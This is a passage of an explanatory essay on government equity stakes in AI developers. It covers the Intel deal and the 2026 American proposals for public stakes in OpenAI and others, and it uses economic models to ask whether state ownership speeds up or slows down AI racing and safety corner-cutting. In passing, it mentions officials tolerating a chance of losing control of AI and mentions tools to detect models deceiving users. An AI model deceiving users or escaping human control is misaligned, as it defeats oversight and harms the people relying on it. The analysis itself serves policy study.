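# State ownership of AI developers and national-champion racing

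## What state ownership of an AI developer means

State ownership of an AI developer means that a government, or a body it controls, holds an equity stake in a company that builds artificial intelligence systems. An equity stake is a share of a company's ownership that carries a claim on its profits and usually voting rights. It can range from a small minority to the whole company. Funds belonging to Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi have stakes in Anthropic, one of the American frontier developers (the companies that build the most capable AI models). The US government has announced no stake in any frontier developer, but it became the largest shareholder of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. In 2026 a senator, the president and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each proposed some form of partial ownership of AI companies by the American public.

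People disagree about what a government would do with a stake in an AI developer. Some expect it to push the company to go faster and to protect it from safety rules and foreign competitors, because public money would depend on the company's success. Others want public ownership so that the public can slow the technology down. Still others think rivalry between the United States and China already drives policy so strongly that a shareholding would change little. Much depends on the terms, since a 5% stake without votes would give the government far less control than a 50% stake with half the votes.

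### Owning, funding, buying and regulating

A government can be a company's owner, funder, customer or regulator, and people arguing about AI policy often confuse these roles. As an owner it holds shares, so it gains when the company's value rises and loses when it falls. As a funder it gives grants or loans for a purpose, such as building a factory, and its interest normally ends when the company has built the factory or repaid the loan. As a customer it pays for a product. The US Army's contracts for the B-17 bomber in the 1930s gave it aircraft but no share of Boeing. *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, includes those contracts in its history of federal support for industry. As a regulator, a government sets rules and penalties, which it can do without funding the company or owning shares in it. In June 2026 the US government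 put export controls on Anthropic, a company in which it had no announced stake.

Some deals fit none of these descriptions. TechRepublic noted in *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal* that Nvidia and AMD, which design AI chips, must pay the US government a percentage of their revenue from selling such chips in China. This arrangement gives the government a share of revenue but no ownership of either company.

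The Intel deal converted promised subsidies into government-owned shares. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories on American soil, the Biden administration had awarded Intel $7.9 billion, according to CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal*. Intel had received $2.2 billion of that. The Trump administration then took shares in exchange for the remaining $5.7 billion and another $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips securely for the Defense Department. It got 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, which was below the market price, as Evertiq reported in *US government takes 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025). The government spent no more than it had already promised, but its return now depends on Intel's share price. It could lose money, as it did on the General Motors stock it acquired in the rescue of the car industry after 2008. It ended up about $10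 billion short when it sold that stock, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

These distinctions matter most when one government has two of these roles at once. Axios observed in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) that if the US government took a stake in OpenAI, it would have a vested interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. A government that only buys from OpenAI may also want the model early, but it has no stake that loses value when its regulators delay a launch.

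### Votes, board seats and vetoes

A shareholder benefits from the claim on profits through dividends or a higher share price. Even a small stake in a large AI company is worth a lot. Axios calculated in *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) that 2% of a company worth $3 trillion comes to $60 billion, and concluded that the government would have a financial incentive to help such companies grow. But the claim on profits provides only an incentive, and a shareholder needs some further right to change what a company does.

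Shareholders ordinarily exercise influence by voting. They elect the directors and approve major steps such as mergers, usually with one vote per share, although a company can issue shares that carry many votes or none. A board seat gives more influence than a vote at the annual meeting, because a director sees internal information and helps choose the chief executive and approve plans, but one director among ten can be outvoted every time. A veto is a right to block particular decisions, regardless of the size of the holding. In China, the state can hold a special management share, also called a golden share, in a private company. This is a small stake, often about 1%, that gives the state a board seat or a veto. With it, the state can have more say over the company than the US government has over Intel with about 10%.

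Intel described the US government's stake as passive. The government has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it has agreed to vote with the board on most matters that need shareholders' approval. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the shares would be non-voting, OPB reported. Non-voting shares would leave the decision to the other shareholders, whereas shares that must follow the board add a block of nearly 10% to management's side in a contest with investors. In a regulatory filing quoted by TechRepublic, Intel warned that the government's holding reduces the voting and governance rights of other stockholders.

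One term of the deal does constrain Intel's strategy without a vote. The government received a five-year warrant, which gives it the right to buy a further 5% of Intel at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, drops below 51%. Intel's managers can still sell control of that business, but if they do so while Intel's shares trade above $20, the government could buy shares below the market price at the other shareholders' expense. Influence may also be informal. Some analysts OPB cited wondered whether companies that wanted to please the president would now order more of Intel's chips.

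Who casts the government's votes matters as much as how many it has. A minister can use a stake for short-term political purposes more easily than an independent fund can. The Hoover Institution points to Canada's public pension fund, where the board rather than elected politicians appoints the managers and sets investment policy. The federal government cannot change the fund's governing law without broad agreement among the provinces. Norway's fund, worth about $2 trillion, has a reputation as the best-governed in the world, but the country's parliament still argues about which companies the fund should exclude and how it should use its rights as an owner.

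### National champions and race dynamics

A national champion is a domestic firm that a government favours so that it can win against foreign rivals. This support can include subsidies, contracts, protection from imports or lenient rules, none of which require the government to own a share. State investment also doesn't necessarily make a firm a national champion. Singapore's investment in Anthropic, for example, gives it a financial interest in the company, but Anthropic is American and so is not Singapore's champion.

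Intel comes closer to the definition. According to CSIS, the government's 2008 bailouts were meant to prevent an economic collapse, whereas its stake in Intel is meant to secure American capabilities in a sector it considers strategic and to reduce dependence on foreign supply chains. In a statement carried by S&P Global, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, made the same case, calling Intel the only company that both develops and manufactures the most advanced logic chips in the United States.

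Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to be less cautious because it expects others to get ahead. Suppose two developers have each finished a new model, and each would spend three more months testing it if the other did the same. If each expects the other to release immediately, each has a reason to do so too, and neither gets the testing that both wanted. States can face the same pressure. A government that believes a rival state will not wait has a reason to discourage delay at home, whether or not it owns shares in the companies.

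State ownership could add to the pressure, because the state may want its company to win. A state with enough votes could instead order the three months of testing, though it would still have to worry about a competitor it does not own.

### Governments that already hold shares

Anthropic is an example of how much state money frontier AI companies have already taken. Its backers include sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds, from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi (Fortune, 2026). In February 2026, GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, and the investment firm Coatue led a $30 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion (GIC, 2026). GIC also co-led the next round, in May, and the significant participants included Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, and MGX, a technology investor from Abu Dhabi (GIC, 2026). According to The National (2026),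 the May round raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and MGX had also taken part in the February round.

| Government | Investor | AI companies | Size and rights, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | MGX | Anthropic | Took part in the February and May 2026 rounds |
| Singapore | GIC, Temasek | Anthropic | GIC led the February round with Coatue and co-led the May round |
| Qatar | Sovereign wealth fund | Anthropic | A financial backer |
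| United Kingdom | Sovereign AI Unit | British AI companies | Budget of up to £500 million, announced in 2025 |
| France | Bpifrance, the public investment bank | Mistral AI | Minority stake |
| China | State funds and special management shares | Several developers | Special shares, often about 1%, with a board seat or veto |

The table includes stakes bought for two different purposes. The Gulf and Singaporean funds have bought into a company based and regulated abroad, and their announcements describe the purchase as an investment. Britain, France and China put money into companies at home, and the idea of a national champion applies to these. An American stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would also be domestic, but on a different scale, because these companies lead the field and the government that would own part of them can also restrict their models.

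### The American proposals of 2026

OpenAI published its version first. On 6 April 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026), it released a policy paper that called for a "Public Wealth Fund". The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Noema, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). Governments and AI companies would work out together how to seed it. It could hold diversified long-term assets, so it might own little of OpenAI. OpenAI described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" on its page for *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, had meanwhile been privately promoting the concept to administration officials.

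Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to have control as well as money. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article published by his office, he proposed that the government have voting shares and equal representation on each company's board, with the power to block decisions that hurt citizens. Days later, on 5 June, President Trump surprised the industry by discussing a public stake with reporters aboard Air Force One. It "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", he said, in remarks that Axios reported in *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"*. Trump expected that Americans would like AI better if they shared in its profits. He also said that the United States was leading China in AI and should keep the lead, and he did not suggest slowing development. People in the industry who liked the idea of a public stake had 1–5% in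 mind.

Some of Trump's advisers had doubts about government stakes. Axios reported that David Sacks, who had just left his post as White House AI adviser but still advised the president, had publicly cautioned against them, partly from libertarian conviction and partly because of what Democrats might do with them once in power. The second reason applies to any design, because a later administration could actively use a stake that an earlier one held passively.

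Two cabinet members differed on where the shares should go. *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) reports that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, favoured using them to seed Trump Accounts, while Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. Trump Accounts are a federal savings scheme for children under 18, with a one-time government contribution of $1,000 for citizens born from 2025 to 2028. Under Lutnick's plan, a public body would hold the shares and could vote them if its rules allowed. Under Bessent's, the shares would belong to children, so the state would no longer own the stake.

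Sanders introduced his bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the equity of AI companies, payable in shares, and so put half of each company into a public fund. The terms, as set out in the summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, reach well beyond the frontier developers:

- The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. It would fall due 90 days after the law took effect, or 90 days after a company grew large enough to qualify.
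- Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from their AI operations, so that the public owned half of the AI business alone.
- A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no party could have more than four. One seat would go to a specialist in AI safety.
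- The fund would pay out 5% of its market value each year, and none of its money could go to bailing out AI companies.

Companies would hand over shares "in exact proportion" to those outstanding, which suggests that a founder's class of shares with extra votes would be cut in half like every other class. Unlike the earlier article, the summary does not mention reserved board seats. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority but could not pass one alone.

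Sanders explained the purpose in his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, saying that the public "must have the ability to slow it down". The release values the fund at $7 trillion and puts the first annual payment at more than $1,000 a person, which is consistent with paying out 5% of the fund, or $350 billion, to about 340 million people. But AI companies that spend heavily on growth may not pay dividends that large, in which case the fund would have to sell shares to cover the payments and would lose voting power each year. The commission's mandate covers both public safety and financial solvency, so a commissioner who wanted to hold back a profitable model would have to weigh one against the other. The design is unlikely to be tested soon, since Roll Call (2026) judged that the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress.

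On 2 July, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares, possibly as a counter-offer. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026). Under the proposal, OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund, and other AI companies would give similar stakes. The Fulcrum estimates that the total would be around $800 billion if Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Nvidia and Meta all did so. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that they were very preliminary.

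Nobody has said whether the government's shares would carry votes, which is the most important term left open in the report. A nonprofit foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and has legal control of it, so giving the government real voting power might require renegotiating that control. Congress might also have to authorise the fund. Altman says OpenAI would give away the $42.6 billion so that the public can share in the gains. In a discussion for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby mentioned other theories, including that Altman wanted the government or the public on his side, or wanted federal contracts. If those theories are right, OpenAI would be giving up the shares in exchange for the government's goodwill, which would matter more than its votes. Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, argued that full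 nationalisation of the frontier companies was coming whichever plan succeeded first.

Tom's Hardware reported in July that Anthropic, Google and Meta had given no sign that they would take part in OpenAI's scheme. The summary of Sanders's bill quotes Anthropic's own suggestion of "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI", so the company's absence from the scheme does not amount to opposition in principle. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after a stock offering that raised about $93.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Bessent Says Anthropic Founder Plans Large Trump Accounts Donation* (2026). A government with the money and the legal authority can now buy Anthropic shares on the open market, without the company having to offer them.

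The transfers that companies and founders promised in the autumn were for children's accounts. On 20 November Bessent said that one of Anthropic's founders would make a large gift to Trump Accounts, but he did not name the founder or the amount. Five days later SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic files for IPO*), promised one share to every active account, and Elon Musk promised to match it (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts*). Berkowitz (2026) valued the pledge at $18 billion, double what Musk had offered in October (*Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*). Lin (2026) reported that SpaceX will issue new shares for its half, which dilutes its existing investors, and that Musk's half must wait until June 2027, when restrictions on selling his shares end (*Elon Musk vows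 a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*).

By early December 2026, no frontier developer had announced a transfer of shares to the US government itself. The promised gifts follow Bessent's plan more closely than Lutnick's, and they give the government no vote, board seat or veto at any AI company. They may still give the government an interest in SpaceX's share price, since millions of families with the stock in a child's account would notice if a new safety rule made the price fall.

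## The argument that ownership speeds up the race

Earlier releases, larger data centres, lighter rules and more foreign customers can all raise the value of an AI company, and most of them also speed up AI development. Critics of public stakes expect a government that owns shares to start wanting these things too. It would be well placed to get them, because it also writes the rules the company must follow and negotiates with the countries where the company sells.

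An official deciding whether to delay a model already has to weigh caution against a smaller lead over China. If the government owns a stake in the developer, delay also has a financial cost. This is true even if no one is corrupt and the government's shares carry no votes. Political leaders could then tie their reputations to the company, and the government could protect it at home and help it abroad. A rival state could respond by backing its own companies harder, which would make losing look more likely and add to the pressure to hurry.

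The best evidence of how the Trump administration behaves as a shareholder comes from Intel. Because Intel makes chips, this evidence can show whether the government helps a company it partly owns, but not whether officials would overlook a dangerous AI model.

### From the share price to the rival's response

The revenue can be large. The government's Intel shares, which cost $8.9 billion, were worth about $36 billion after the company's first-quarter 2026 results, according to The Next Web's *US government's Intel stake jumps 300% to $36B*. President Trump described the incentive within days of the purchase, writing "I love seeing their stock price go up" and promising to help companies that made such deals, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump defends $11B Intel stake*. He later made a similar case for stakes in AI companies, which Hale (2026) summed up in *'It would make 'em rich'*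 as a plan to enrich the American people.

How much the government would lose from caution depends on the size of its stake. A delay that took a tenth off OpenAI's $852 billion valuation would cost the government $4.3 billion if it held 5% of the company, and $42.6 billion if it held half. The government already gains from a profitable company through taxes, so a small stake may add little to its interest in the company's success. But a share price can fall on the day a regulator announces a delay, while any loss of tax revenue may be years away because a company that spends heavily on growth may owe little tax on profits until then.

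The government's financial interest could also extend beyond one developer. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, raised the prospect of a federal stake in Nvidia. Nvidia sells chips to many AI developers, so the government, as a shareholder, would gain from heavy spending by any of them.

Prestige may matter as much as money, and it does not necessarily depend on the size of the stake. On 30 April 2026 Trump wrote that he was "very proud" of Intel and had made the country over $30 billion on its stock in 90 days, according to the Miami Herald's *Donald Trump endorsed this stock and the market reacted*. After Intel's first-quarter results, The Next Web had put the entire gain since the purchase at $26.5 billion. A president who takes personal credit for a rising share price has a reason to avoid decisions that would make it fall.

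Protection at home is the step that bears most directly on safety, and the one where the vested interest Axios described would matter most. Critics of public stakes would expect the government to hesitate before limiting the release of a model from a company it partly owned, or before placing that company under export controls like those it put on Anthropic.

The Intel deal gives this prediction some support. Intel's original grants came with conditions, including union crews to build its factories, a five-year limit on share buybacks and a promise to invest $100 billion of its own money. The government dropped these conditions when it converted the grants into shares. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, described the deal as handing over "billions of dollars to Intel, with no meaningful strings attached", The Next Web reported. But the administration had opposed the conditions from the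 start, so it might have dropped them without taking any shares. The conditions also didn't concern product safety.

The government can also use its power over other companies and foreign trade to find customers for a firm it part-owns. Ann Skeet of Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics told S&P Global that the administration could, for example, let other companies sell in restricted markets such as China only if they used Intel's chips or factories. A government could similarly help an AI developer by pressing allied governments to buy its models or by relaxing export rules in its favour.

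Something close to Skeet's example happened before the government owned any of Intel. In the summer of 2025, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was lobbying against a planned 100% tariff on imported semiconductors. Trump and his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the talks to ask Apple to have Intel make some of its chips, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Long Yue (2026) in *强力施压苹果、英伟达，为了扶持英特尔，白宫“手段尽出”*. Trump said he had decided to help Intel because the United States needed to design and make its own chips. Because the request came first, the stake can't have caused it, but the same wish for domestic chips may explain both.

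Long writes that Intel's chief executive travels to Washington about once a month to meet commerce officials, and that its finance chief briefs the department every quarter, even though the stake gives the government no special right to information. A similarly passive stake in an AI developer could therefore bring its managers into regular contact with the officials who decide on export controls.

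A rival state would respond to what it thought the stake meant, which could differ from its actual terms. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the United States misjudged Soviet progress on intercontinental missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union might have hundreds of them as early as 1959, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of mass production. By the time American officials learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had 4, the United States had built 40. It went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. Similarly, officials in Beijing might see a 5% stake without votes as the start of a national AI programme. But China already holds stakes in its own AI companies, so it may have little reason to change course if Washington does the same.

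### How a subsidy moves profit from one country to another

In 1985 the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer published a model that shows why a government might want to help a company compete abroad. A home firm and a foreign firm sell the same product in a third country. The home government first commits to a subsidy for each unit its firm exports, and then both firms decide how much to sell. The subsidy leads the home firm to sell more, which pushes down the price. The foreign firm then earns less on each additional unit and cuts back, so the home firm takes sales and profit from it.

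The home country gains if the extra profit exceeds the cost of the subsidy. In the model, its gain is W = xp − cx, where x is the home firm's sales, p is the price and c is the cost of making one unit. The subsidy does not appear in the formula because it only moves money from the country's taxpayers to its firm. The country gains because the foreign firm sells less.

Spencer and Brander (2008) illustrate the result with invented figures for Boeing and Airbus in their encyclopedia entry *Strategic Trade Policy*. With no subsidies, each company earns 25. If Europe alone pays Airbus a subsidy of 6, Airbus's profit rises to 41, which leaves Europe with 35 after the cost to taxpayers. Boeing's profit falls to 5. The two sides together get 40 instead of 50, because the companies sell more aircraft at a lower price and the difference goes to foreign buyers.

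| | United States does not subsidise | United States subsidises |
|---|---|---|
| Europe does not subsidise | 25 each | United States 35, Europe 5 |
| Europe subsidises | Europe 35, United States 5 | 10 each |

Europe does better by subsidising, whatever the United States does. It gets 35 instead of 25 if the United States holds back, and 10 instead of 5 if the United States subsidises too. The United States faces the same choice, so both subsidise and get 10 each, although they could have had 25 each by agreeing not to. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The history of Airbus offers a test of whether governments behave this way.

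The model only partly supports the argument about AI. It concerns subsidies, and it treats a firm's profit as a national gain whether the government or private citizens own the shares. A government with no stake in OpenAI therefore already has this reason to help it beat a Chinese competitor. A stake strengthens the reason only if the government values its own revenue more than its citizens' profits. It may well do so because, as Spencer and Brander note, raising money through taxes distorts the economy, which makes other sources of public revenue more attractive.

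In an earlier version of the model, from 1983, when the government subsidises research, the foreign firm responds by doing less. A race therefore requires the foreign government to subsidise research too.

If the firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, a government usually does better to tax exports than to subsidise them, as Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986. The tax leads the home firm to raise its price, its competitor does the same, and both earn higher profits. AI developers compete in both ways, since they build computing capacity years ahead and undercut each other's prices. A government would need to know a good deal about the industry to tell which policy would work better.

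### How rivalry wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which haste can cause a disaster, a risk that Brander and Spencer's model leaves out. Each competitor, whether a company or a state, chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance equals its capability minus its safety level. The competitor with the highest performance wins and deploys its system. The winner's safety level is the probability that the system avoids a disaster, so a level of 0.8 leaves a 20% chance of one that harms everyone.

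Winning safely has a value of 1 and a disaster has a value of 0. A competitor that loses to a rival whose system works safely gets 1 − η, where η (eta) stands for enmity, a measure of how bad it is to lose. A competitor with an enmity near 0 hardly minds who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

When the two sides know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/η, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues derive this formula as a special case of a broader model. If the leader chose complete safety when its lead was small, the laggard could overtake it by being less careful. The leader therefore gives up just enough safety that the laggard would rather lose than take the risk needed to win.

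Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.25. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. If enmity doubles to 0.5, the leader's safety level falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%. If its lead then grows to 0.5, it chooses complete safety.

State ownership could raise enmity, and so the risk, because a government with money and prestige at stake minds losing more. The government's help could also extend its company's lead, which would lower the risk unless the rival state helped its own company too. If both states help equally, the lead stays the same and the higher enmity still raises the risk.

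*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what happens when one developer gets cheaper computing power. Each developer divides its computing power between safety and performance. Where more capable systems are much harder to make safe, a modest subsidy for one developer makes a disaster more likely, because that developer puts much of the extra power into performance. A very large subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because competitors can barely keep up and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A government could perhaps leave a small domestic competitor that far behind, but a rival state with its own budget is unlikely to let this happen to its developers.

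The danger also depends on how reliably effort leads to victory. Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck and found that states generally give up less safety when the outcome is uncertain, because cutting corners improves their chances less. In their example, the atomic bomb, scientists in several countries were still publishing important findings about nuclear fission when nobody knew whether a bomb was practical. As American officials grew confident that it was, they spent heavily and went ahead with the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. If officials believe that whoever spends most on computing power will win, owning a stake in a developer is more likely to make them hurry.

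Luck also changes the effect of knowing a rival's capabilities. In the original model, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous when enmity is high, because two competitors who discover they are close cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when luck matters enough, open information is safer than secrecy. A government that part-owned a company and made it keep its progress secret could therefore raise or lower the risk.

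*Safety Not Guaranteed* models how states decide when to use a risky technology. In the model, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the technology unless it catches up with the leader. Whether a rival responds to a government's ownership stake therefore depends on how hostile it is and how far behind it is, as well as on whether it knows about the stake.

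### A worked example

An illustrative example with made-up numbers shows how ownership can push in either direction. Two equally matched states each have a 50% chance of building a powerful AI system first. If one of them rushes alone, its chance rises by 30 points to 80%, but rushing adds a 10% risk of a disaster that costs it D. Its gain from rushing is:

0.3 × (value of winning − value of losing) − 0.1 × D

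Suppose rushing raises a state's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and the chance of a disaster by 10. If the state values winning at 10 more than losing and a disaster at −60, its expected gain from rushing is 3 − 6 = −3, so it holds back. Now suppose that owning part of the company raises the gap between winning and losing to 25, because the state would gain revenue and prestige from a win. The expected gain becomes 7.5 − 6 = 1.5, so the state rushes, as it would at any gap above 20.

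A private company may rush much sooner because others bear most of the damage. If it counts only 20 of the 60, it gains 3 − 2 = +1 from rushing even when the gap is 10. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) makes a related point with a model of two AI firms that each count only their own lost profits from a disaster. In that model, the firms would find it easier to slow down if they also counted losses to society.

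| Who decides | Winning minus losing | Disaster cost counted | Gain from rushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State without a stake | 10 | 60 | −3 |
| State with a stake | 25 | 60 | +1.5 |
| Private company | 10 | 20 | +1 |
| Private company with state help | 25 | 20 | +5.5 |

If a state took control of the private company, counted the full damage of 60 and still valued winning at only 10 more than losing, it would stop the company from rushing. The arrangement in the last row is more worrying, because the state has a stake without votes and helps the company, so the company too values winning at 25 more than losing. The managers still decide, and they still count only 20 of the damage. This combination produces the strongest reason to rush. A passive stake like the government's in Intel would be closer to it than a stake with half the votes.

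Rushing also gives the other state a reason to rush. If both have a gap of 25 and both rush, their chances of winning return to 50%. If their 10% risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%, and each state's expected loss is 0.19 × 60 = 11.4. Neither wants to stop alone, because its chance of winning would fall by 30 percentage points and it would still face a 10% risk from the other. As with the export subsidies, both would be better off if neither rushed.

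*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result about the gap, using a model in which two states choose whether to race or pause and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the winner's advantage is smaller, a less severe catastrophe is enough to make a mutual pause stable. The paper does not discuss ownership, but if an ownership stake made winning more valuable, a pause would be harder to sustain.

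Even a state that counts all the damage may not hold back. In the example, its own rushing adds to the risk. If it believes its rival will cause the same disaster anyway, rushing adds no risk and the second term disappears, so the state gains 3 from rushing even with a gap of 10. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) develops this reasoning for a race in which the winner takes nearly everything. When waiting gives a competitor no protection from a shared catastrophe, a higher risk does not deter it from racing. Officials might also accept the risk knowingly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

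### Links that need evidence

The models show what would follow if a government stake widened the gap between winning and losing, but not whether it does. The Intel case doesn't settle the question, because the government was already helping the company before it owned any shares. A better test would compare how governments treat firms they part-own with how they treat similar private firms, especially when a safety rule would cost the firm money.

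A government that owns part of a company also may not count the full national damage from an accident, or may not have enough control to make the company count it. It would also have to be willing to stop a project that was losing money or looked dangerous, even after its leaders had publicly taken credit for it. The argument also requires the rival state to respond to the stake itself. If China would spend the same amount on AI whoever owned OpenAI, American ownership could still make an American company less careful, but it would not make China go faster.

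## The argument that ownership slows development down

Governments often take longer than private companies to hire people, buy equipment and approve decisions. An AI developer under state control might be slow in the same ways, and the officials in charge might be more reluctant than private managers to approve a risky release. Some people oppose public ownership because they expect it to slow development, while others support it for the same reason, since a slower developer would have more time to make its models safe.

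### Where the delay would come from

Pay limits could slow a state-run developer by driving away its staff. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. They would bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service and let anyone dissatisfied leave for a private lab. Many of the best-paid researchers might leave. The agency would then take longer to produce new models, but it could also lose the people who know how to make them safe.

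Buying equipment would take longer too. Public bodies usually have to invite bids, record why they chose a supplier and answer complaints from losing bidders, while a private competitor can order chips as soon as it has the money. Auditors would then examine what the agency had done. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, says an American government project could face scrutiny from inspectors general, who can subpoena information, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates how agencies spend public money. Officials who expect an audit have a reason to collect approvals before they act.

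Officials have more to lose from a bad decision than to gain from a good one. An official who approves a model that later helps someone attack a hospital may have to explain the decision to Congress and may lose their job. If the official instead delays a safe model by six months, few people will notice the benefits they missed. Ministers are in a similar position, because journalists and opposition politicians would blame them for a scandal at a state company. A founder whose shares could gain billions has a much stronger reason to take the risk.

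But officials who fear scandal will try to prevent only the failures they expect to be blamed for. A minister may worry more about a chatbot that insults voters than about a rare disaster that would probably happen after the next election.

### Why a public manager cuts fewer corners and improves less

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models how ownership affects a manager's incentives, in order to work out when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a company to do so. Its main example is prisons. No contract can cover everything that might happen in a prison, so someone must have the power to decide what the contract leaves open. This power, which economists call residual control rights, belongs to the company in a private prison and to the government in a public one.

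In the model, a manager can put effort into two kinds of idea. One reduces costs but also harms quality, and the other improves quality. A private manager can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps all the savings. To be paid for better quality, the manager has to negotiate with the government, which is the only customer, and they split the gain equally.

A public manager needs the government's permission for either kind of idea. The government cares about quality, so the two sides bargain over the savings minus the harm to quality. The public manager is also easier to replace, because the government can hire someone else to carry out part of the idea. In the model, λ (lambda) is the fraction of the gain that depends on keeping the original manager, who gets half of that fraction. If λ is ½, a public manager gets a quarter of the net gain.

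Suppose a cost cut saves 10, harms quality by 8 and takes effort worth 3, while a quality improvement is worth 6 and takes effort worth 2.

| | Cost cut | Quality improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Net gain before effort | 10 − 8 = 2 | 6 |
| Manager's effort | 3 | 2 |
| Effect on society | −1 | +4 |
| Private manager receives | 10, so makes the cut | 3, so makes the improvement |
| Public manager receives | 0.5, so does not | 1.5, so does not |

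An AI developer might cut costs by skipping a month of safety tests, or it might improve safety by developing a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. State ownership would discourage both the skipped tests and the new safety method.

With these numbers, society gains 3 under private ownership and nothing under state ownership. State ownership does better if the shortcut causes enough harm. Hart and colleagues assume that a cost cut always saves more than the damage it does, but this may not hold when an AI developer skips tests. If the tests cost 10, skipping them did damage of 60, and the government found out too late to prevent it, society would lose 53 from the shortcut and gain 4 from the improvement. It would then be better off with the public manager, who did neither.

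The result also depends on how hard the manager is to replace. If λ is 1, the public manager gets half the net gain, which is 3 for the quality improvement and 1 for the cost cut. Only the quality improvement is worth the manager's effort, so the manager pursues that alone. Society gains 4, the most it can get from these two ideas. Leading AI researchers are hard to replace, so the model may favour employing them in a public lab, but only if the government rewards them for their ideas. Civil-service pay limits could prevent that.

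The evidence from prisons is limited. Hart and colleagues estimated that private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper per prisoner, mainly because they paid guards less. In a 15-month comparison in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51. The prisons may have counted injuries differently, and three prisons are too few to show a general pattern.

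The same economists favoured private suppliers for weapons, because innovation matters a great deal there and the government can write performance requirements into the contract. Whether AI is more like weapons or prisons depends on how well a government can specify safety in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that developers cannot yet build a full safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe) for models much more advanced than today's. If so, any contract or regulation would leave many safety decisions to the developer, and who controlled the developer would matter more.

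The model leaves out competition for customers, which AI developers face. Customers can switch to another company if an AI system works badly, so even a private owner has a reason to maintain the quality that customers notice. The risk that a system could help a stranger make a biological weapon gives customers less reason to switch than poor performance does.

### People who count the slowness as a cost

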